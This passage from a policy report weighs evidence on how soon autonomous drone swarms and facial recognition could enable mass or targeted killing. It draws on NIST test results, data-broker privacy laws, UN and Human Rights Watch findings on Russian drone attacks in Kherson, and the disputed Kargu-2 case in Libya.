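In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine studied the danger of small drones to American troops. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reported that the committee thought the Army also needed countermeasures against coordinated groups and swarms, which "could be used much sooner than the Army anticipates". Warwick's *U.S. Army Underestimating Drone Swarm Threat, Report Says* described the public text as an abbreviated version of a report produced for the Army. The detailed findings are classified, so outsiders cannot fully check how the committee estimated when swarms could be used.

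*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) is a UNIDIR study written to inform the CCW talks about human control over weapons. Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland fund the programme that produced it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reviewed the literature, interviewed 21 people and brought 15 specialists together in Washington. They concluded that military swarms were "not yet operational" and the technology "rather brittle". Existing swarms had carried out narrow tasks, such as flying in formation, mapping an area or patrolling a boundary. The researchers had hoped to learn from operational experience but found none, so their judgement rests on prototypes and expert opinion. They nonetheless called the prospect of swarms "very real" and saw no reason why a swarm could not carry weapons.

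Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also questioned the assumption that swarms will be cheap. Each drone can in theory be simple and expendable, but they found that swarms could be relatively expensive to develop and produce, particularly if the drones had to search for and identify targets. A whole swarm might not cost less than one capable robot. This casts doubt on one of the conditions behind Russell's argument, though prices may have fallen in the six years since.

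The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached a similar view of civilian swarms in a 2023 *Science & Tech Spotlight*. GAO found that most applications were still relatively simple and that keeping track of many drones in uncontrolled surroundings remained a significant challenge. It described the use of swarms as limited, even though its definition was loose enough that three drones following pre-programmed paths could count as one.

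*Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, considered whether intelligent swarm technology was available and examined scenarios in terms of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. It covered the next three years, three to five years ahead, and five to ten years ahead. It described drone technology as both a current and a growing threat. This sounds more alarming than UNIDIR's conclusion partly because it covers single drones, which were already dangerous in 2024, as well as swarms. A technology can also pose a growing threat before it is reliable.

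### Why recent verdicts differ

*Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* (Bates and Quick, 2025) is the most dismissive recent assessment. Bates and Quick, who specialise in software that spreads decisions across many machines, drew on three years of interviews with at least a hundred experts and reported "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". By their definition, the drones in a swarm must build a shared picture of the situation, decide together what to do and adapt when it changes, without a central controller or a leader. This excludes, for example, a hundred drones under one operator. Bates runs a start-up that licenses the kind of software they urge the Pentagon to buy. That does not make the finding wrong, but a strict definition makes the unmet need for such software look larger.

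Kallenborn, whose case for treating some swarms as weapons of mass destruction appears above, uses a looser definition and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the Modern War Institute's *Swarm Clouds on the Horizon* (2024), he counts any drones that communicate and collaborate towards a shared objective as a swarm, and says that "drone swarms are here". His combat example is Israel's use of a swarm against Hamas in May 2021, in which the drones searched for targets and relayed information to Israeli forces. Bates and Quick would presumably count this group as a swarm only if it could have reorganised itself without a controller. The two articles could therefore accept the same account of what the Israeli drones did and still disagree about whether swarms exist.

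Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, takes a position between these two. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), he argues that the current technology is best described as one operator controlling several machines. Developers have shown this in live-fire trials, but nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Tollast warns that this doesn't make the technology useless, since it may suit other kinds of war better.

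Jake Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, agrees that swarming is immature. A former US Army aviation officer, he interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He found that at least one pilot still controls each group of coordinated drones. In January 2026, the head of a Ukrainian drone autonomy company called the state of swarming "overstated". CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the drones in Ukraine.

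The strict definition of swarming is less reassuring about mass killing than it seems, because the scaling argument does not require the drones to cooperate. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli remarked that it is unclear in *Slaughterbots* whether the drones communicate. Tollast writes that one person can now reliably control 100 drones. Bates and Quick would not call this swarming, but it already removes much of the need for pilots. However, the scaling argument also requires each drone to choose and attack a person without supervision, which is a different achievement from one person directing 100 drones.

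### From demonstration to use

Drone light shows are weak evidence because the aircraft follow pre-set paths, face no opposition, and fly at a site and in weather the organisers choose. If a few aircraft fail, they only leave a gap in the picture, and the organisers can try again the next night.

Research flights can be more informative because the drones may really coordinate, but they usually share some of these advantages. Tollast recalls that experiments with a small number of drones at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2006 took weeks to plan. Researchers can also repeat a failed trial, and a company can choose which attempt to publish. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli discuss a Turkish manufacturer's 2019 video of a swarm making a joint strike. They think such videos can look "incredibly sophisticated" while leaving important questions about communication, navigation and command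 unanswered.

Opponents widen the gap between laboratory and field performance because they study a system and change their behaviour. Steckler reports that US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. He also reports that object-detection software small enough to run on a device such as a drone performs roughly 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. A good laboratory result may therefore come from software too large to run on the drone, tested on people who were not trying to deceive it.

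Steckler also compares small drones with Waymo's self-driving cars, which are larger, carry far more equipment and drive on roads that the company has already validated. Waymo still uses remote staff to help the cars in difficult situations, so he infers that reliability will be harder to achieve in combat. Russell's point that a weapon need not be as reliable as a car does not apply to an army that has to operate near its own soldiers and obey the laws of war.

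Battlefields may also be harder for swarms to navigate than the places where civilians live. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at CNA, an American research organisation, told The Cipher Brief that a static environment would be easier for a swarm to navigate than a moving force. He thought the necessary elements existed but that "none of it has really come together yet". Poor results in combat therefore do not prove that an attack on an undefended place would fail, although the people there would move too.

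In *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, Ditter (2025) reviewed Chinese military and technical writings from 2020 to 2024 for CNA under a US federal contract. He notes that China's production figures demonstrate industrial capacity, not what its army can field. Drone light shows are also a poor measure of military capability. Chinese state television reported a test in 2021 of equipment meant for up to 200 drones. A Chinese air force professor called it a very important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that he did not think China had one yet. Some of Ditter's sources were published by the organisations that conduct this research, and those organisations have reasons to emphasise progress.

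### Testing, organisation and scale

Testing one drone thoroughly does not establish how a swarm will behave. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that interactions between the machines can produce group behaviour that nobody programmed and that is hard to explain from the rules for each machine. Some of the experts they cite consider such behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think careful design and modelling can control it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting a group's behaviour from its members' rules. Until developers have one, they have to test the whole group under realistic conditions and against an opponent.

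Such testing takes a long time even for a single aircraft. Steckler describes an uncrewed American naval helicopter that first flew about a year after the Navy awarded the contract in 2012, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Citing RAND, he puts testing and evaluation at 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons.

An armed force also has to reorganise to use drone swarms. When the US Air Force began testing a swarm of 103 very small Perdix drones, its planners at first asked for a separate flight plan for each one. The drones worked out their own routes in flight, so the planners had to learn to assign an area instead. This problem was minor, but Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) expect many larger ones. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, which draws on RAND's research for the Pentagon, they conclude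 that using cheap drones in large numbers will require coordinated changes in doctrine, organisation, training, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy, as well as in equipment.

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme with money and political support, to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler reports that it had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. Two officials who had worked on it blamed bureaucratic obstacles, and Steckler also partly blames America's weak manufacturing base. If the world's best-funded military missed its target so badly, a small group seems to have little chance of assembling a large and reliable force.

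That inference is only partly sound, because some of the Pentagon's difficulties are specific to large governments. A terrorist group has no procurement rules and may not care about accidents or the law. A force that accepts some failures can also field systems much faster. According to Steckler, Ukraine cut its approval process for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

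Ukraine can skip tests because it has a large supply of drones and uses them every day, so it soon finds out which ones work. A group acting in secret has little chance to learn through use, and one failed attempt may lead the police to it. Skipping tests saves time but does not make the weapons reliable. States can combine trials, engineers and manufacturing over many years. For example, Ditter thinks it likely that dozens of Chinese institutes connected with the aviation and shipbuilding industries are working on swarms, alongside military academies and universities.

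Kallenborn expects this advantage to depend on the kind of swarm. He thinks governments should assume that basic swarms will spread worldwide, but not that complex ones will, "at least not soon". At least eleven states had announced swarm programmes when he wrote in 2024. A demonstration does not always need a national laboratory, since engineering students at MIT designed Perdix, but a Pentagon office sponsored that project and the military provided the aircraft that launched the drones.

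Better software may narrow the gap in skill. Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues rapidly reviewed academic and industry literature for *Knowledge Gaps and Future Vulnerabilities Arising from New and Emerging UAS Technology*, to inform the US Department of Homeland Security's planning over the next five years. They found that AI reduces the skill an operator needs and enables autonomy and swarms. This would help small groups that lack trained pilots, but it would do much less to help them predict whether a large force will work.

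### Forecasts and expert opinion

Forecasts about drone attacks often concern different events. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, judged in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* that the probability of a mass-casualty attack with armed drones at a large public gathering "remains low". CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025), however, predicts that drones will probably pose "an unavoidable threat to American forces" in any future conflict. The two are compatible, since the first is about crowds of civilians and the second is about soldiers at war. Both forecasts cover piloted drones as well as autonomous ones.

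Estimates such as "low" and "growing" are also as hard to check afterwards as Scharre's forecast. A probability can double and still be low, and an attack would not by itself show that an earlier estimate of "low" was wrong.

The interviews behind the swarm reviews do not provide a better estimate of the likelihood of mass killing by drone, because none of them surveyed expert opinion on that question. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli convened 15 specialists to discuss human control, Bates and Quick focused on how drones coordinate, and Steckler asked about obstacles to military adoption. Most of the people interviewed also worked on the technology or for the armed forces, and may know little about terrorists' intentions.

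In October 2025, several American agencies held a three-hour exercise on a hypothetical attack by a swarm of small drones on people leaving a university. Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* (2025) reports that such an attack could overwhelm local, state and federal responders. But the organisers assumed a working swarm, so the exercise did not test whether anyone could carry out the attack.

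Past predictions have both underestimated and overestimated swarms. Tollast cites a 2007 study which predicted that one person would never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems; he considers 100 drones possible today. By contrast, the British defence secretary said in February 2019 that the United Kingdom would field swarming drones by the end of the year, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no operational military swarm anywhere in 2020. In Britain's 2026 investment plan, AI-enabled swarms are still to be delivered.

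## Identifying and locating individual people

Killing specific people requires recognising and locating them. Companies and police forces use facial recognition and personal data every day, so the evidence about both is much better than it is about swarms.

### One photograph or a whole list

Facial recognition software performs two tasks of very different difficulty. In verification, or one-to-one matching, it compares two pictures to check whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a border gate matches a traveller to a passport photo. In identification, or one-to-many search, it compares one face with every photograph in a collection, which may not include that person. A camera system that scans a street for people on a police list runs this search for each passer-by.

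In both tasks the software turns each picture into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the best-known tests of this software. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes two possible errors: a false match, when two different people score above the threshold, and a miss, when two pictures of the same person score below it. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, so a single "accuracy" figure means little without both error rates.

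Searching a list is harder than comparing two photographs because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. The simplest model treats a search of N photographs as N independent comparisons. If each has a false match rate of f, the chance that an unlisted person sets off an alert is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With a false match rate of one in a million and a list of 10,000 photographs, about 1 per cent of unlisted people would set off an alert. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search programs do not work this way, so testers have to measure those programs' errors directly.

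The accuracy needed also depends on whether a person checks the result. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by the scientist who presents much of NIST's work in this field, separates investigative searches from "lights out" ones. In an investigation, the software returns the most similar faces and a person decides whether any of them match. A lights-out system acts on its answer without that check. An autonomous weapon looking for a named person would be a lights-out system, so a program that usually puts the right face among its top candidates may still be far too unreliable for that use.

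### What the tests measure

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* compiles NIST's results up to March 2026. When comparing two mugshots, the best program missed one true match in 500 when set to allow one false match in a million. In an earlier test, the best program searched 1.6 million mugshots and missed about one listed person in 2,000, while wrongly matching about one unlisted person in 300. Errors have roughly halved every two years over several decades. Good results are no longer limited to one or two companies. Policing Insight reports that the top 16 programs in NIST's table all miss fewer than 1 per cent of people with false matches held at 0.3 per cent.

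These results are for clear photographs of people facing the camera. When the search photographs came from a kiosk, the best mugshot program missed about one person in 30. The Federation of American Scientists considers even kiosk photographs fairly easy to match compared with surveillance pictures. The Federation attributes at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States to mistaken matches. In one case, police relied on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and an innocent man spent 17 months in jail.

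NIST has also tested facial recognition on moving people who are not posing for a camera. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best programs of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The miss rate fell from 35 to 5 per cent in a concourse and from 26 to 1 per cent in a public space. In news footage of celebrities, who often had their faces turned away, it fell from 62 to 20 per cent, although NIST allowed more false matches in that test. Test results from ten years ago are therefore outdated evidence of how well recognition works in crowds.

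The video tests still differ from an attack in important ways. The concourse footage had only 50 volunteers and the public space footage 80. NIST ran the programs on server computers, and Steckler found that software small enough for a drone performs considerably worse. Hom and colleagues also left out people who were trying to avoid recognition. They included some footage shot from far away and from uncrewed aircraft, and accuracy dropped significantly at the longer distances. The tests show that software can now pick out many people in a crowd under reasonable conditions, but not that a weapon could do so reliably while flying among people who are running away or hiding.

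To show the progress and limits of face search, Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it using other photographs of himself, most taken later. Programs available in 2026 identified him from several pictures with deep shadow or an awkward pose, but most or all of the programs still failed on other pictures. He wrote that face search "will succeed 100% of the time" under conditions that include a leading program, a fairly recent photograph of the person in the gallery and a search image without serious faults. Even then, he made exceptions for twins, covered faces and deliberate deception.

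Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother showed that very low-resolution images of different people can receive high similarity scores. An attacker's software may therefore match the wrong person with a high score when it has a bad view, instead of finding no match.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical system scans a million people, 100 of whom are on a list. It finds 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That gives 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 8 per cent of the alerts are correct. The wrong alerts outnumber the correct ones, even though the system rarely flags an unlisted person, because there are nearly 10,000 unlisted people for every person on the list.

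Claims of precise killing in a crowd are therefore weaker than they sound. The 90 per cent figure covers only people on the list, and a weapon that acted on every alert would mostly attack people who are not on it. When a police camera wrongly flags someone, an officer can look at the person, ask for identification and apologise, whereas an autonomous weapon would attack without any human check.

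But an attacker who is willing to kill bystanders would care about wrong alerts only if they wasted weapons or warned the intended victims. The more important number for that attacker is the 10 per cent of people on the list whom the system misses.

The 8 per cent figure also depends heavily on the false alert rate, which is much lower in some real systems. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in London were correct in 2024–25. The false alert rate was 0.0003 per cent, about 300 times lower than in the example. At that rate, the imaginary system would give about three wrong alerts, and 97 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

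London's police deployments of live facial recognition are strong evidence that a well-run system can search a crowd with few false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists just over a dozen confirmed false alerts between January and early September, and most deployments had none. However, it does not count the people on the watchlist whom the system missed, and a strict matching threshold may have kept false alerts low by missing more of them. The record therefore cannot show how many intended victims a similar system would find. The conditions were also favorable, because the police choose where to put the cameras and people walk past them without knowing that recognition might put them in danger.

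The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd, even when the software is equally good. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one alert, which was false. That is almost exactly the Metropolitan Police's rate of false alerts, but here the system found nobody on its list, so its only alert was wrong.

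### Errors that fall on particular groups

False matches are much more common among some groups than others. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that, among the ten leading programs in NIST's one-to-one tests, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for people born in West Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe. It was 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. Missed matches varied much less between these groups and depended more on lighting and the camera.

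Some of the measured gaps may exaggerate the difference between faces, because photographs from different countries can vary in quality and some carry the wrong name. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that in practice his company finds gaps of about 1.5 times between racial groups. In searches, a group with more photographs in the gallery also has more chances of a false match. In an example from NIST, one program gave false alerts for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The gallery held only about three times as many East Asian women, which explains little of that gap. With another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

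British tests show how much the choice of program and threshold matters. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports that a program that searches the national police database wrongly identified 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects. The Home Office admitted the problem but said it arose on certain settings, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the program was several versions out of date.

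Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* examines a different program, designed for live cameras, and reports no statistically significant differences between groups at the two stricter of three settings. On London's streets, eight of ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few either to measure a gap or to rule one out.

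These figures cover mistaking one person for another, not how well software can guess someone's ethnicity or religion. They still matter for attacks on groups because the software most often confuses people who resemble each other. In one of Grother's charts, false matches between young men were far more common when both were born in the same region. If a list consisted mainly of people from one ethnic group, most of the strangers the software mistook for them would probably belong to that group too.

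A government persecuting a minority might not see such errors as failures, since killing unlisted members of the group could serve the same purpose as killing those on the list. Developers can narrow the gaps, and NIST (2019) found that the programs with the most even results were also among the most accurate. But fairer software would not make a system safe if the government using it intended to harm a group. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Chinese government already uses facial recognition widely to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

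### Finding people without searching a crowd

Knowing where someone lives narrows an attacker's search to a few people and may make facial recognition unnecessary. Data brokers collect addresses from public records and commercial sources, and people-search sites offer them to the public, often cheaply or for free. People use these services for ordinary purposes such as tracing lost relatives and checking tenants, but stalkers and killers also use them.

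In the early hours of 14 June 2025, a gunman dressed as a police officer killed Melissa Hortman, the leading Democrat in Minnesota's House of Representatives, and her husband Mark at their home. He also wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette at theirs. According to federal court filings, he went to the homes of two other lawmakers that night but did not attack them. Investigators found notebooks with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, some with home addresses, and a list of people-search sites.

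The filings do not establish that he needed sold data to find his victims, and politicians' addresses often appear in public records as well. But the case shows that locating chosen victims through commercial data is already a danger without drones, recognition software or any technical skill. The gunman had to travel to each house himself, and he reached only a few of the people he had named. According to Russell's scaling argument, autonomous weapons would remove this limit. Whether they could depends on the weapons, but the list of names and addresses would already exist.

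Address records go out of date and mix up people with the same name, and even a correct address does not show whether anyone is at home. One of the other two Minnesota lawmakers, for example, was away on holiday. An attacker with thousands of records would have far more errors to deal with and less time to check each one.

### Laws on personal data

American laws protecting home addresses are uneven, and most were passed in response to particular attacks. Congress has not passed a general privacy law. In December 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many data brokers like credit-reporting agencies, which would have restricted what they could sell and to whom. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025, a month before the Minnesota shootings.

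In July 2020, a lawyer who had appeared before the federal judge Esther Salas came to her home posing as a delivery driver, killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. New Jersey enacted Daniel's Law that November. The law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and close family members living with them demand that a company or website stop disclosing their home address or unlisted telephone number. The recipient has ten business days to comply. A 2023 amendment required courts to award at least $1,000 for each violation and allowed people to transfer their claims to someone else. The company Atlas Data Privacy then sued more than 100 businesses on behalf of about 19,000 people.

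As passed in 2020, the law protected people in certain jobs, which did not include state legislator. It also leaves out the journalists, activists and ordinary citizens whom a politically motivated attacker might target. People who qualify must make the demand themselves or through someone else, and a company that nobody has contacted can keep publishing.

Data companies argue that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it punishes them for publishing truthful information that is often on public record. A federal judge refused to dismiss Atlas's cases on that ground in November 2024. The companies appealed, and in 2025 the appeals court asked New Jersey's Supreme Court how much at fault a company must be to be held liable. The answer matters beyond these cases because a law that punishes innocent oversights is harder to defend than one that punishes carelessness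 or defiance. In a separate case in June 2025, the state's Supreme Court ruled against a journalist who wanted to publish a police director's exact address. He had obtained it lawfully and wanted to show how far from the city the director lived. His case shows that such laws can keep an address out of a news story even when it is a legitimate part of that story.

California's Delete Act of 2023 required the state's privacy agency to build a platform where any resident can send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, instead of contacting hundreds of companies separately. The platform opened to the public in January 2026. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days, delete the data and keep deleting whatever they acquire later. A broker that fails to do so faces a fine of $200 a day for each request. The independent audits that should show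 whether brokers are complying do not begin until 2028.

The Delete Act leaves a serious gap in protecting home addresses because it does not cover information lawfully available from government records, which can include property records. Companies can also keep data they collected directly from their own customers, and a broker that never registers will not receive deletion requests. Deleting a broker's data does not remove copies it has already sold. Even so, the act would probably make it harder to find a Californian's address through a casual search, and it requires far less of the person at risk than New Jersey's law does.

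Two federal measures address data sales to hostile foreign governments, which could use the data to fill gaps in what they know about Americans. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, in effect since June 2024, bars data brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. Sensitive data under the act includes precise location, biometric data such as face scans, ethnicity, religion and military service, but not a home address alone.

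The Justice Department's bulk data rule came into force in April 2025, and duties to check and audit transactions followed that October. It adds Cuba and Venezuela to the countries covered and applies to other businesses as well as data brokers. It covers most kinds of data only above a threshold, which is 1,000 people for biometric data and 1,000 devices for precise location data. There is no minimum for data marketed as relating to current or recent government employees, including soldiers. The rule also requires American companies that sell covered data to other foreign buyers to forbid resale to the listed countries, which makes it harder to evade a ban on direct sales by using an intermediary.

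However, the rule's definition of personal identifiers leaves out contact details that are linked only to other contact details, so a list of names and home addresses can fall outside it. The rule is better designed to prevent someone from combining such a list with location histories or biometric data, which would make it more sensitive. It does not protect against a foreign government stealing the information, and neither federal measure restricts sales to a buyer inside the United States who is acting for himself, as the Minnesota gunman apparently was.

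## What current wars show

The best-documented campaign of deliberate drone attacks on civilians is Russia's around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, where human pilots chose the victims. There is less evidence that software has chosen victims, and most of it comes from Libya and Gaza.

### Attacks by human pilots

Russian forces captured Kherson in 2022 but withdrew that November across the Dnipro River, which has since separated the two armies there. In mid-2024, Russian drone operators began systematically attacking civilians on the Ukrainian side. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, is the fullest account of the first ten months of these attacks. The commission, which the UN Human Rights Council created, interviewed 91 people from the affected area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and worked out the location of 124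 of them.

The pilots watched live video from the drones and could see whom they were attacking. They followed people who were walking, cycling, driving or waiting for buses, sometimes over long distances, and also attacked ambulances and fire engines. Many victims were older people who could not get away quickly. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the commission identified no soldiers or military equipment at the sites it investigated.

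Telegram channels linked to the Russian units posted hundreds of videos from the drones' own cameras, often with background music. The videos show what a pilot could see at the moment of the attack, which makes them unusually good evidence of intent. They are much less reliable for judging how often attacks succeeded, because the people running the channels chose what to post.

Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) reached similar conclusions from separate research. Human Rights Watch interviewed 59 people and documented at least 45 apparently deliberate strikes in two riverside areas, Antonivka and Dniprovskyi. In eight cases it matched witnesses' accounts to videos on Russian channels. Two of the videos show Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two. A drone followed her for nearly 300 metres as she cycled to an appointment. She survived with a broken leg and a metal fragment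 in her neck that surgeons could not remove.

In May 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that the individual attacks were war crimes and that the campaign amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. It found that the main purpose was to spread terror, and that posting videos of people being killed and injured was a further war crime, an "outrage upon personal dignity". Human Rights Watch also found apparent crimes against humanity. In October the commission (2025) extended its findings to more than 300 kilometres of waterfront in three regions. It also concluded that Russia was using the attacks to drive people from their homes, which is the crime against humanity of forcible transfer. In May it had said only that the attacks might amount to that crime.

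These are investigators' findings, and prosecutors would still have to prove each defendant's guilt in court. Russia does not recognise the commission and has left 35 of its written requests unanswered. The commission also tried to investigate Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, but it had no access to those areas and could not reach a conclusion. The lack of Russian cooperation therefore leaves the account of Ukrainian conduct incomplete, but it does little to weaken the findings about Kherson, because much of that evidence came from the attackers' side.

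### The casualties in Kherson and across Ukraine

Local authorities told the commission that drones had killed over 200 civilians and injured over 2,000 in the three regions between July 2024 and the autumn of 2025. UN human rights monitors separately count civilian casualties from short-range drones throughout Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* cites their mid-2025 report, in which the Kherson region accounted for 62 per cent of these casualties from Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory.

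The danger has since spread well beyond Kherson. Casualties from short-range drones across Ukraine more than doubled in 2025, according to the United Nations in Ukraine. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reported a record monthly toll for June 2026, and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reported that July was worse. The toll had fallen by October, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine.

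| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | United Nations in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | United Nations in Ukraine |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 | UN News |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | Frontliner |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine |

In the Kherson region, weapons of all kinds killed six civilians and injured 105 in October 2026, fewer than in previous months. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine thinks a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson city, may partly explain the drop. During the ceasefire, the monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, though mines still caused some. If the attacks stopped because commanders agreed to stop them, that would fit the commission's finding that the Russian units operated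 under a centralised command.

The deaths are only part of the harm. Antonivka had 4,570 residents in May 2024 and 2,300 by December, according to figures the city council gave Human Rights Watch. Most grocery shops in the affected areas closed or moved, and buses stopped serving much of Antonivka. One woman told the commission that she could not hang her laundry outside because it would show that people lived in her house. In Kyiv in August 2026, the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, said that attackers had also hit clearly marked aid vehicles and that this "does restrict what we can do", as quoted in Euronews' *Russian drones threaten civilians and aid work in Ukraine* (2026).

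### What Kherson implies about mass killing

The pilots in Kherson chose their victims mainly by location. Telegram posts mapped a "red zone" and said that anything moving inside it was a target. Neither investigation describes pilots working from a list of names or using facial recognition. Of the three claims about mass killing, the campaign is therefore most relevant to the one about killing whoever is present. It shows that an army can terrorise a city and empty whole neighbourhoods with small drones, most of them modified civilian models, and that this does not require autonomy.

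Kherson is weaker evidence that small drones kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. The Russian units had trained pilots, a steady supply of drones and a position just across the river, yet they killed a few hundred people in more than a year of attacks. In October 2026, short-range drones killed 68 civilians in Ukraine, while glide bombs killed 92 and long-range missiles and drones killed 177. Those totals partly reflect how often each weapon was available and where Russia used it, so they do not measure what each could do. But they suggest that small piloted drones have added to the danger from older weapons without replacing them.

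Autonomy might raise the death toll if a shortage of pilots was limiting it, as Russell's scaling argument implies, but the investigations do not establish whether there was such a limit. Residents also adapted by staying indoors or leaving, which would limit deaths from autonomous drones too. However, the attacks on houses show that staying indoors gave only partial protection.

The campaign weakens one argument for keeping a person in control. Scharre accepted that human operators can restrain a dictator because they may refuse to kill. In Kherson, the operators could see that they were attacking cyclists and people walking their dogs, and they attacked them anyway. Some operators may have refused, which the videos would not show, but enough took part to sustain the campaign.

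The presence of pilots made the crimes easier to prove because investigators could infer intent from what the pilots saw before attacking. If software had picked the victims, prosecutors would have had to prove what the commanders who deployed it knew and what they had instructed it to attack. Video of the attack alone might not show either.

Drones have also killed many civilians in Sudan, where the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. On 4 December 2025, drone strikes hit a kindergarten and a hospital in the town of Kalogi. The World Health Organization reported 114 deaths, including 63 children. Sudanese officials blamed the Rapid Support Forces. The strikes that day killed over half as many people as more than a year of attacks along the Dnipro. The death toll is not evidence of how the attackers chose the buildings, including whether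 software chose them.

### The disputed attack in Libya

The most famous alleged autonomous attack on people took place in Libya in 2020. The evidence for it is a short passage in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The panel wrote that remotely piloted combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to their operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

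In May 2021 news organisations reported that a drone might have attacked people autonomously for the first time. The word "or" in the panel's sentence leaves open which weapons carried out which attacks. The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not say that it had operated autonomously on that occasion or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The panel was monitoring an embargo, so its main point was that the weapon had reached Libya, however it found its targets.

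STM's chief executive denied that the Kargu-2 could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. His denial does not settle the question either, because the company had an interest in making it and had previously advertised the drone's autonomous features. Kallenborn wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that May that a flying killer robot had "quite possibly" been used in Libya.

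Records from the Kargu-2 or testimony from its operators could settle what happened, but neither is public. Even if the strongest reading is correct, the weapon attacked retreating armed men and vehicles on a battlefield where the side using it may have expected few civilians. That would be weak evidence that software can find a particular person.

### Terminal guidance and swarms in Ukraine

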